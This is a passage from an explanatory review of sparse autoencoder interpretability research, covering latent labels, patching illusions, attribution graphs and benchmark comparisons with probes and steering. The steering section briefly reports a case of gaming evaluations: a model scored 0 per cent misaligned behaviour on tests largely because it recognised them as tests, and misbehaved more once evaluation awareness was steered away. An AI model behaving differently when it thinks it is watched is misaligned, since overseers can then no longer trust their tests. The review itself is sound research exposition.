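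That range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and it uses only the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. The paper's main results give detailed counts for 14 configurations, in which 23 to 66 per cent of candidates showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. This second range is better evidence that many of these latents respond mainly to wording.

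The candidates that inserted tokens had barely affected then faced a search for counterexamples, with at most 20 per configuration:

- Gemini 3 Pro read the latent's strongest tokens and passages and proposed what pattern it detects.
- It wrote text that fits the pattern but involves no reasoning. This counted as a counterexample if the latent reached more than half its highest activity on the reasoning samples.
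- It also paraphrased passages of reasoning without changing their meaning. These counted if the latent's activity fell below 5 per cent of that maximum.
- The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early after three counterexamples of each kind.

Gemini classified all 248 latents tested in the 14 configurations as responding to something other than reasoning, 236 of them with high confidence. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to academic phrases such as "We are given".

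This is good evidence against calling these latents "reasoning features", because they can activate on text without reasoning and stay inactive on text with it. It is weaker evidence about how often the label is wrong, since a few counterexamples written for the purpose can contradict a label that is right about most ordinary text. Gemini also proposed the pattern, wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification. Running the same search on a latent known to track meaning would show whether any latent can pass.

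The result doesn't rule out that the models reason or that autoencoders capture some of that reasoning. Ma and colleagues note that reasoning could be spread over many latents, mixed with cues in a single latent, or stored nonlinearly. A small steering test adds little evidence. The paper's abstract describes its effects as minimal, but strengthening one latent cut accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 37.9 to 13.6 per cent. That could mean the latent matters for reasoning, or just that strong steering disrupts the model.

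### One label for many latents

A label can predict a latent's activity well without identifying that latent, because other latents can fit the same label. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The 722 latents had only 235 different labels, and 101 latents were labelled "plural nouns".

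Picking out one of 722 latents takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits. The label supplies 6.65 bits on average, which leaves 2.85 bits, or as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven latents. This overstates the problem, because McCann pooled two models and many layers. The "plural nouns" latents come from 18 layers, and it would be unsurprising for several layers to each have one. But some latents share a label even within a single layer and component, including ten labelled "she" and nine labelled "he".

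Some of these labels left out differences that the researchers had recorded in their notes. The notes describe some "plural nouns" latents as active in algebra, and others as active in scientific text or in several languages. McCann proposes testing whether a label distinguishes its latent from the most similar ones. A scorer would compare a passage that activates only the labelled latent with one that activates only a similar latent, and judge which fits the label better. Accuracy near 50 per cent would mean that the label doesn't distinguish the two latents. McCann has not yet run this test, which would cost about 32 times as much per latent as ordinary detection.

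### Scoring without labels

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, test whether the passages on which a latent is active have something visible in common, without using written descriptions. An evaluator sees four such passages and one on which the latent is inactive, and has to pick out the inactive one. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Paulo and Belrose served as the human evaluators for 105 latents from the small model SmolLM2-135M. They were right 64 per cent of the time, and 78 per cent when the passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with theirs.

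A version that takes less compute uses a small embedding model to test whether active passages are more similar to each other than to inactive ones. Its scores correlated at 0.78 with the human results, compared with 0.77 for fuzzing and 0.48 for detection. Leaving out the label therefore gave no clear advantage over fuzzing. Detection may have done worse partly because it was the only one of these methods that didn't highlight tokens.

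Paulo and Belrose also ran a version in which all five passages activated the latent, but one at a different strength from the rest. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a weakly active passage from strongly active ones 51 per cent of the time. So a latent's weak activations can look different from its strong ones, which is a problem for labels written only from the strongest examples.

Intruder detection has some of the same weaknesses as the label tests. The intruder comes from text that activates other latents, so it is rarely similar to the passages that activate the latent being tested. A latent for "can't" could therefore pass as a latent for all negative contractions. The test also uses only passages on which the latent is known to be active, so it can't reveal related passages on which the latent is inactive.

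### Describing a latent by its effects

All these scores concern the input, but a description can also state what a latent does to the model's output. Some labels in McCann's data do this, such as "promotes singular verbs". Both kinds of description can be right about the same latent. For example, according to the notes, some "plural nouns" latents also predict "are" or "were".

An explainer writes an output description by looking at how strengthening the latent changes the model's predictions. According to Feldhus and Kopf, researchers test the description by strengthening the latent and checking whether the output changes as described, for instance whether a particular word becomes more likely.

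## Does the model use the features that are found?

A latent can match its description on every passage and still play no part in producing the model's output. To test whether it does, researchers change the latent's value while the model runs and see whether the output changes. Such experiments have confirmed some detailed accounts of how a model arrives at an answer. They can also mislead, because an edit may change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use, or leave it unchanged because another route compensates.

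### How to edit a latent

Researchers edit latents in three main ways:

- Ablation sets a latent's value to zero or to its average.
- Patching gives a latent the value it has on a different prompt.
- Steering adds a chosen amount of the latent's direction to the activation, even where the latent was inactive.

Each of these turns the latent values z into an edited list z′. The obvious next step is to decode z′ and put the result in place of the model's activation. But an autoencoder never rebuilds an activation exactly, so this also deletes everything it failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference that the edit makes to the original activation h (x in the earlier formulas):

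h′ = h + D·(z′ − z)

For example, suppose h is (4, 3). Latent 1 has the value 4 and the direction (1, 0), and latent 2 has the value 2 and the direction (0, 1). The reconstruction is (4, 2), so the error is (0, 1). Suppose the model's output is the first number in h plus twice the second.

| Edit | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3) | 10 |
| Ablate latent 1 and keep the error | (0, 3) | 6 |
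| Ablate latent 1 and drop the error | (0, 2) | 4 |
| Ablate nothing and drop the error | (4, 2) | 8 |

Ablating the latent lowers the output by 4. If the reconstruction error is left out, the drop appears to be 6, because leaving it out lowers the output by 2 even when no latent is edited. Real errors can be large. The fully trained autoencoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* left 11 to 20 per cent of the variance unexplained, which could easily affect the output more than a single latent does.

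Keeping the error doesn't guarantee a realistic activation. Strong steering, or activating two latents that never occur together, can put the model in a state that no text would produce, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works. Using only values that the latent takes on real text reduces this risk. Pushing the activation equally far in a random direction tests whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect.

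### When an edit works by the wrong route

Researchers can also patch along any direction v of length one, whether or not it belongs to a latent. They measure how far the source and base activations lie along v, then move the base by the difference:

patched base = base + (source·v − base·v)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead. Consider two units. Unit 1 is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing later in the network reads it. Unit 2 is 0 on every prompt, but the output would change if it changed. The source is therefore (1, 0) and the base is (−1, 0). With v = (1, 1)/√2, the source lies at 1/√2 and the base at −1/√2, so the difference is √2:

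patched base = (−1, 0) + √2·(1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

Patching along the diagonal direction takes the signal from unit 1 and writes part of it to unit 2. This changes unit 2 from 0 to 1, which changes the output, even though the model never uses unit 2 to convey the concept. Patching along either unit alone would have no effect, because the model doesn't use the value of unit 1 and unit 2 is 0 in both activations.

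The full example, which resembles the three-number activation discussed earlier, adds a third unit that normally determines the output. An input x produces the activation (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third, which is x. Patching from x = 1 into x = −1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (0, 1, −1). The output becomes 2 − 1 = 1, the same as for x = 1, although the third unit is still −1.

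Makelov and colleagues then looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model completes with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads pass along the position of the repeated name, but had found no significant contribution from the MLP (the block of neurons in each layer) between these heads. Makelov and colleagues trained directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the answer as intended. They expressed the model's preference for the right name in log-odds and measured how much each patch reduced it. A reduction above 100 per cent means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

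| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| A trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The trained MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, as the two-unit example predicts. Many such directions are possible because this MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions cannot affect anything later. The direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds, kept most of its effect in a similar check, so patching can find a route the model really uses.

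### The reply, and what remains

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended DAS, which several of them had developed. They first applied the check to the three-unit network, where (0, 0, 1) is supposed to be the right direction. The part of that direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that part alone has only 20 per cent of the effect, so by this standard the right direction would also be an illusion.

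That figure depends on leaving the part at its reduced length. If we scale it to length one, as the patching formula requires, it has the full effect. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. But the misleading direction also passes the check, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way. The three-unit network is therefore too small for the check to distinguish the correct direction from the misleading one. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the check can be informative there.

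Wu and colleagues also objected to the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they regarded as finding nothing. The preference measure can fall by half while the answer stays the same, for instance when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component can matter without flipping the answer on its own. In a second experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably replied that such a direction would probably not generalise.

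The deepest disagreement is about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues hold that these directions reflect the geometry of the model's activations. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between the two directions is artificial in the three-unit network, where rotating the axes swaps their roles. But in GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

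Both sides expect such directions to be common in MLPs, and Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the GPT-2 experiment. A successful patch therefore shows that a direction can control the output, but not that the model normally uses it. To show normal use, researchers also need to check whether the part that later components read varies between prompts without intervention.

The same caution applies to sparse autoencoders. A latent reads the activation through its encoder weights and writes along its decoder direction, so it could read a signal the model doesn't use and write to a direction that is normally inactive. Unlike DAS training, autoencoder training doesn't reward changes in the model's output, so latents may be less prone to this. Lamsiyah and colleagues raise this possibility but don't claim that all trained autoencoders have the problem.

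### When ablation misses a feature

Ablating a feature may change nothing even if the model uses it. In the earlier two-node network, either node could replace the other. A backup can also be inactive until another component fails. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues, who found that later components in language models that were normally inactive on a task became active when an earlier one was ablated.

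Suppose the output is a + b, where a is normally 3 and b makes up any shortfall below 3. Normally b is 0 and the output is 3. If we ablate a, b rises to 3 and the output doesn't change. If we hold b at 0 during the ablation, the output falls to 0. Ablating a on its own therefore shows only whether the model can do without a, and we need to hold b fixed to see whether the model was using a.

Testing one component at a time can also miss features spread over several. Wu and colleagues trained a direction in each attention head of one GPT-2 layer. Patching any single head flipped none of the answers, but patching a direction in the layer's combined attention output flipped about 48 per cent. The same problem arises with sparse autoencoders when a feature splits among several latents, because ablating one of them may understate how much the model depends on the feature. Ablating the whole group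 helps, provided the researcher has found all the latents in it.

### Does activity identify the latents that matter?

Most researchers choose which latents to edit by how strongly their activity correlates with some behaviour. Guo and colleagues proved that this correlation does not in general determine what an edit will do. In their example, an activation contains the same number twice, (X, X), and the output depends only on the second copy. A probe that reads the first copy predicts the output perfectly and implies that raising that copy by 1 will raise the output by 1, but this edit does not change the output.

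They propose estimating each latent's effect from the model's gradients instead:

attribution = average over prompts of (edit × slope of the output)

If an edit moves the activation by 2 along a latent's direction and the output rises by 0.3 per unit, the attribution is a predicted change of 0.6. Guo and colleagues tested such predictions on four pairs of model and autoencoder, with eleven tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. For latents with large probe coefficients, the coefficient typically overstated the effect of a small edit by a factor of more than 100, while the attribution was almost exactly right.

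They also compared ways of ranking latents that had already passed a statistical test of association. Attribution gave the top rank to the latent with the largest steering effect in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with three for the test statistic and one for the probe coefficient. They then ablated sets of up to ten latents on new prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had a larger effect than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probes in every combination tested, and a larger average effect than sets chosen by the statistical test in three of the four models.

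Activity is therefore a reasonable way to find candidates but a poor way to predict which will matter most. The comparison favours attribution, because it scores methods by the size of an effect, which is what attribution estimates. A large effect also may not be the intended one. The estimate holds only for moderate edits. When latents were set to five times their highest observed value, the estimate was wrong by more than half its size for most of them.

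### Do latents with good descriptions steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They compared how well descriptions predicted the latents' activity with how well the latents steered the model. For the steering score, a language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the described concept (C), followed the user's instruction (I) and read fluently (F):

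steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a latent gets no credit for filling the text with its concept if the text no longer makes sense.

Autoencoders with better descriptions tended to steer somewhat better. About 65 per cent of pairs of autoencoders ranked in the same order on both scores, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no association, was 0.30, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The link was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, with a tau of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. There was no clear link at an L0 of 520 or more.

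Part of the link may come from the scoring method, because the judge looks for the concept named in the latent's description. A wrong description can therefore lower the steering score even if the latent has a strong and consistent effect. The comparison is also between whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether the better-described latents within one autoencoder steer better.

Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that, when strengthened, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering scores by an average of 53 per cent over the best previous selection method, and steering scores were no longer linked to description scores. These results and those of Guo and colleagues suggest that researchers should choose latents for an intervention by their effects on the output.

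### Sparse feature circuits

A more ambitious claim is that certain latents work together to produce a behaviour. Earlier circuits consisted of neurons and attention heads, which are often polysemantic. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) builds circuits from latents instead. It uses gradients to estimate each latent's effect on a chosen output, then connects the latents with the largest effects in a network. The network also includes the reconstruction errors as nodes, to show how much of the behaviour the latents leave unexplained.

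Marks and colleagues tested circuits of latents by intervening on them in grammatical agreement tasks, such as whether "the keys" takes "is" or "are". Lamsiyah and colleagues accept this as evidence that the latents play a role in the computation in the tested setting, and ask for tests on other tasks and kinds of text. They also warn that a link in a circuit diagram may be based on correlated activity, similar directions, a gradient estimate or an intervention, but only an intervention tests whether one latent depends on another.

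The most practical test in *Sparse Feature Circuits* is a method called SHIFT, in which a person reads descriptions of the latents a classifier relies on and ablates those that seem irrelevant to its task. For the earlier classifier of professors and nurses, these would be the latents for gender. Marks and colleagues report that SHIFT made a classifier generalise better. This is evidence that the descriptions were right and that the classifier used those latents, since ablating them would otherwise be unlikely to help. It doesn't show that the ablated latents contained nothing else. Marks and colleagues also built an automatic pipeline that found thousands of circuits, far more than people could check in this way.

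### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs trace how latents affect one another on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which uses transcoders instead of ordinary autoencoders. A transcoder also has sparse latents, but it learns to predict a component's output from its input. In the paper's cross-layer version, each latent reads the activation at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The latents can then replace the model's MLPs, which gives a "replacement model".

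1. The researchers run a prompt through the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between tokens.
2. They run the same prompt with latents in place of MLPs, keep the recorded attention patterns fixed, and add back whatever the latents failed to reproduce.
3. They calculate how much each active latent contributes to each later one, by multiplying its value by the weight that connects them.
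4. They remove the less influential latents and links. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20 per cent.
5. They label the remaining latents, group similar ones by hand, and test the resulting account by editing latents in the original model.

After step 2, the output matches the original exactly only because the researchers have added the errors back. Without that correction, the largest replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers excluded prompts where the original's prediction was wrong or made with very high confidence.

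Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph contains a route from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". It also contains a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". The researchers tested the longer route by editing groups of latents:

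| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" barely changes, and the model names other state capitals. |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital. |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate the "California" latents from a prompt about Oakland | The model answers "Sacramento". |

The swap is the strongest of these tests because general damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce "Sacramento". The result is good evidence that the model can use a representation of the state to choose the capital. Swaps with places other than US states also worked, but some needed stronger edits, perhaps because those latents fit less naturally into the computation.

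In another case, the model completed a couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The researchers suppressed these latents and activated one for "green". This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break, which is fairly specific evidence of planning. They found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the relevant latents.

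Experiments on an arithmetic example only partly supported the proposed explanation. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one set of latents that estimates the size of the sum and another that computes its last digit. When they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for the 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The results are better evidence that the model uses two separate routes than for a precise account of how it computes the last digit.

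### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They are evidence that particular mechanisms exist, but not of how often the method works on prompts that other people choose.

The replacement model also omits important parts of the computation, including how attention patterns are computed. It takes these patterns from the original model, so a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. In one example, the model completed an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", but the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acted mainly through attention.

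The reconstruction errors are another gap, because nobody can interpret them. In one example graph, 61 per cent of the influence on the output traced back through latents to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from errors. Even with 30 million latents, the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of about 22 per cent.

Cross-layer latents can also hide steps. In a graph built from transcoders trained separately on each layer, latents for "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer version reduced this to a short path, which is easier to read but inaccurate if the model really repeats the step.

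Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the graphs predict the effects of edits to the original model. The predicted influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablation. When they made the same edits in the original model and the corrected replacement model, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew substantially over further layers, so short links in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

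Some agreement between graphs and edits is automatic, because the edits hold attention patterns fixed and the procedure guarantees that some effects on nearby latents will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also chose their labels and groups before they saw the results of the edits, which made it harder to fit their interpretation to the results. According to Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the work.

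### Are latents better units than neurons?

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), directly tests whether latents correspond to the variables a model uses better than simpler units do, which case studies do not show. It covers four tasks and five models. In one part, a method has to locate a variable that matters to a task, such as the position of a name. The benchmark then changes that variable through the units the method chose and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. RAVEL applies a similar test to facts about cities and people.

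DAS did best, while the latents of sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's own neurons. This is unsurprising for DAS, because researchers train it on examples of the variable it has to find. Its success also doesn't establish that the model normally uses the direction it finds, since a direction trained to change the output can do so by a route the model doesn't normally use. For sparse autoencoders, doing no better than neurons is a worse result than losing to DAS, because their main purpose is to provide better units than neurons. Another part of the benchmark compared ways of finding the components that matter most for a task. Gradient-based attribution was among the best methods, which fits the results of Guo and colleagues.

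In a later competition on the same benchmark, methods that allow nonlinear transformations of the activations were substantially better at locating variables, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). Some variables may therefore not lie along linear directions. But a more flexible method can also more easily create effects that the model would not produce by itself, so it needs a stricter baseline, such as the same method trained on a randomised model.

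Other comparisons favour sparse latents. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) tried to remove concepts from Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model by suppressing either latents or neurons. Latents gave more precise control when the researchers weakened the units instead of switching them off. Ameisen and colleagues also found that transcoder latents were easier to describe than neurons and reproduced the model's outputs better. These tests measure different things from the benchmark. A latent can isolate a concept better than any neuron does and still not match the variable that the model uses in a particular task.

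Neurons may nevertheless be better units for circuits than early work suggested. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that a small share of a model's neurons can be enough to describe a circuit. If that holds widely, researchers will need to show what a circuit made of latents adds to one made of neurons, which are already part of the model and leave no reconstruction error.

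## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods at practical tasks?

Sparse autoencoders do not beat simpler methods on most of the tasks where researchers have compared them. Ordinary probes detect a named concept about as well or better, and prompts and plain steering vectors usually control a model better. Sparse autoencoders do best when researchers don't know in advance what to look for.

We might expect sparse autoencoders to beat linear probes because their latents could let a classifier learn a concept from few examples. Suppose a company wants to flag sarcastic reviews and has 20 labelled examples. At each layer of Gemma-2-9B, an activation has 3,584 numbers, and a linear probe with that many weights can almost always separate 20 activations perfectly, even if the labels were assigned at random. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the probe has found sarcasm. A classifier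 that uses only one sparse autoencoder latent, say latent 812, needs to fit only a threshold. If the latent really matches the model's sarcasm feature, 20 examples should be plenty, and the classifier should keep working on new kinds of reviews.

How well a latent matches a feature is only loosely related to how useful it is, though. Latent 812 could match the feature exactly and still perform worse than a probe that also picks up star ratings and exclamation marks. A latent that responds only to exclamation marks could make a decent filter without representing sarcasm.

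There is also a reason to expect latents to do worse than raw activations. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out that an autoencoder's only input is the activation, so its reconstruction can't contain information that the activation lacks, and usually contains less. But a classifier also has to be able to use the information. For example, if a network stores two features in one number, as +1 for the first, −1 for the second and 0 for neither, no single threshold on that number can detect whether *either* feature is present. An autoencoder with one latent for the positive part and one for the negative part makes this easy, because the two values add up to 1 if either feature is present and 0 otherwise. Latents can therefore help a simple probe even though they lose information, and experiments are needed to determine which effect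 is larger.

### Detecting a known concept

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task they trained one logistic regression (a linear classifier) on Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token, and another on the latents of a sparse autoencoder for the same model. They also tried four other standard classifiers on the activations, including nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

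They then made the tasks harder in ways that should favour latents. They used few labelled examples, made one class much rarer than the other, corrupted some labels, or tested on a different kind of text from the training data (covariate shift).

Probes on latents won on some of the 113 datasets, but this is expected, since two equally good methods would each win on about half. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding latents would help an engineer who already has the ordinary classifiers. They compared ensembles of ordinary methods with ensembles that also included probes on latents, and could not find a combination with latents that was consistently better.

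They also looked at three side uses that seemed promising at first: spotting spurious correlations, spotting badly labelled datasets, and classifying a text from all its tokens instead of just the last one. In each case, a simple method without an autoencoder got similar results.

The third of these shows how a weak baseline can create an apparent advantage. Suppose a review is sarcastic only in its second sentence. A probe on the last token may miss the sarcasm, while a classifier that pools latents over the whole review can catch it. That difference might come entirely from the pooling. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave ordinary probes a learned way to pool activations across tokens, the advantage of the pooled latents shrank. Gallifant and colleagues had earlier found that latents worked better than last-token activations for classification on Gemma models. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare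 the two studies and warn against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling, because both studies examined pooling and also differed in their data, selection of latents and classifiers.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable latents would generalize better to these prompts, but it did worse than an ordinary linear probe, which performed very well. Autoencoders trained on chat data closed about half the gap. This suggests that part of the problem was a mismatch between the autoencoders' training text and the task's text, so the result applies to the autoencoders available in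 2025 and doesn't set a limit on the method.

The two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But they had also helped develop sparse autoencoders, so any bias they had was probably towards the opposite result.

Results on a separate benchmark, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), agree with these findings. For each of 500 concepts, the benchmark includes artificial texts with and without the concept. According to Peng and colleagues, four baselines beat the autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B. One was logistic regression on the activations, and another used no activations and just asked a language model whether the concept was present.

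Most of these comparisons give the rival method labelled examples. An analyst with no labels can't train a probe but can search a sparse autoencoder's latents for one with a suitable description. Even here, sparse autoencoders now have a competitor that needs no training or labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked individual neurons by the text that activates them and by what they add to the output. At flagging harmful text, these neurons mostly beat searches by keyword or by similarity, but classifiers that had labelled examples to learn from usually did better still.

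### Steering towards a known concept

In 2024 Anthropic strengthened one latent in a version of Claude and released the result as a chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that a latent can steer a model, but the demonstration included no comparison with other steering methods.

In *AxBench*, steering a model towards a concept with a sparse autoencoder worked less well than fine-tuning the model on answers that contain the concept, or just asking for the concept in the prompt. Each test paired an ordinary request, such as "where should I visit today?", with a concept to include, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model scored each answer on whether it was fluent, responded to the request and included the concept. To steer with the autoencoder, the researchers strengthened the latent that best predicted whether a text contained the concept.

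Prompting's win is unsurprising, because developers train chatbots to follow instructions such as "mention the Golden Gate Bridge". For many purposes, writing a prompt is therefore the better choice. Prompting is less suitable for changes the model would notice or resist. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0 per cent, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. In such cases, a latent should be compared with another steering vector rather than with a prompt. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that sparse autoencoders did not beat plain steering there either, despite the effort put into finding cleaner directions.

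The way *AxBench* chose latents probably lowered their steering scores. A latent that predicts whether a text mentions the bridge does not necessarily make the model write about it, as Guo and colleagues proved for edits in general. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored latents separately on how well they capture input patterns and on whether they have an understandable effect on the output. Few latents scored high on both. Discarding latents with little effect on the output raised steering scores two- to threefold, which made latents competitive with supervised methods.

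This reply has held up fairly well. Wang and colleagues also got a large improvement by choosing latents according to their effects, and a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) proposes using a latent's downstream connections to predict whether it will steer behaviour. Much of the original gap therefore came from picking the wrong latents. But Arad and colleagues claim parity only with methods trained on examples, which doesn't change the result for prompting. Parity is also a weak reason to train a dictionary of tens of thousands of latents if a researcher needs only one direction and has examples of the concept. Shone and Dunlap report that single neurons also steer about as well as trained methods.

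### The language-control result

CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether an edit can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct respond in a chosen language while still answering the question. On a score that combines both criteria, a plain difference of means got 84.5, while a version computed through a sparse autoencoder got 42.3.

The two methods are closely related. Every activation is its reconstruction plus an error e:

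x = D·z + c + e

Averaging this over French texts and over English texts, and then subtracting, removes the constant c:

difference in activations = D·(difference in latent values) + difference in errors

The plain method steers with the left-hand side. An autoencoder version that keeps every latent steers with only the first term on the right, so it omits whatever the autoencoder regularly fails to reconstruct. Suppose the average activation is (5, 3) for French and (1, 1) for English, while the average reconstructions are (5, 1) and (1, 1). The plain vector is then (4, 2) and the autoencoder's is (4, 0). If the second coordinate helps the model choose its output language, the autoencoder's vector will steer worse. A version that keeps only a few latents discards more, which helps only if the discarded part was irrelevant or harmful.

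We can't attribute the whole 42.2-point gap to this. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the two scores come from different layers, 20 for the plain method and 25 for the autoencoder, and that the methods differed in which layers were available and how the best setting was selected. Layer 20 may be a better place to change the language. Both edits had a strength of 5, but equal strengths move the activation equally far only if the two vectors have the same length. The result is good evidence that the plain method is better for someone using the benchmark's settings. A test of the autoencoder itself would need both methods at the same layer, with the same search over strengths.

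The same information can also be useful for one task and harmful for another. When people search a multilingual collection, a document's language is a nuisance, because a French query should find a relevant English page. LangSAE improves such searches by using an autoencoder to remove language-related components from text embeddings. Its success doesn't contradict the failure on CLaS-Bench.

### Finding concepts nobody specified

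Peng and colleagues, three of whom later proposed the atomic theory, argue that in all of these results, whether on detection, steering or unlearning (making a model forget something), a person supplies the concept and the method acts on it. Many tools can do that, but far fewer can produce a list of candidate concepts from scratch. Peng and colleagues expect sparse autoencoders to be useful for producing such lists.

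Their main example is hypothesis generation, from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The researcher starts with a large set of texts and a number for each, such as how many readers clicked on a headline.

1. The researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of the texts.
2. The researcher selects the latents whose activity best predicts the number of clicks.
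3. A language model writes a description of each selected latent.
4. The researcher checks on other texts whether the described property still predicts clicks.

The latents from headlines include ones for protests, "how to" instructions, economic inequality and cats. Those from speeches in the US Congress include ones for tax cuts for the wealthy, complaints that Congress is doing nothing and, less helpfully, people named Katie or Kathryn. On real datasets the method produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as the methods it was compared with, and it needed far less computation than recent methods that have a language model propose hypotheses directly. These language-model methods are the right comparison because a language model can also read headlines and suggest what the popular ones have in common.

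The finding is about headlines and readers, so it can be correct even if the embedding model has no real protest feature or a second training run would return a different dictionary. Step 4 replaces the latent with a written description that people can test on fresh data. The finding is only a correlation, however, and someone would have to vary whether headlines mention a protest to learn whether the mention attracts readers.

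Results on language models themselves are more mixed. Nanda and colleagues credit sparse autoencoders with revealing implicit planning and showing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place. They call the method powerful for unsupervised discovery, but advise researchers who know what they want to study to build a dataset for it instead.

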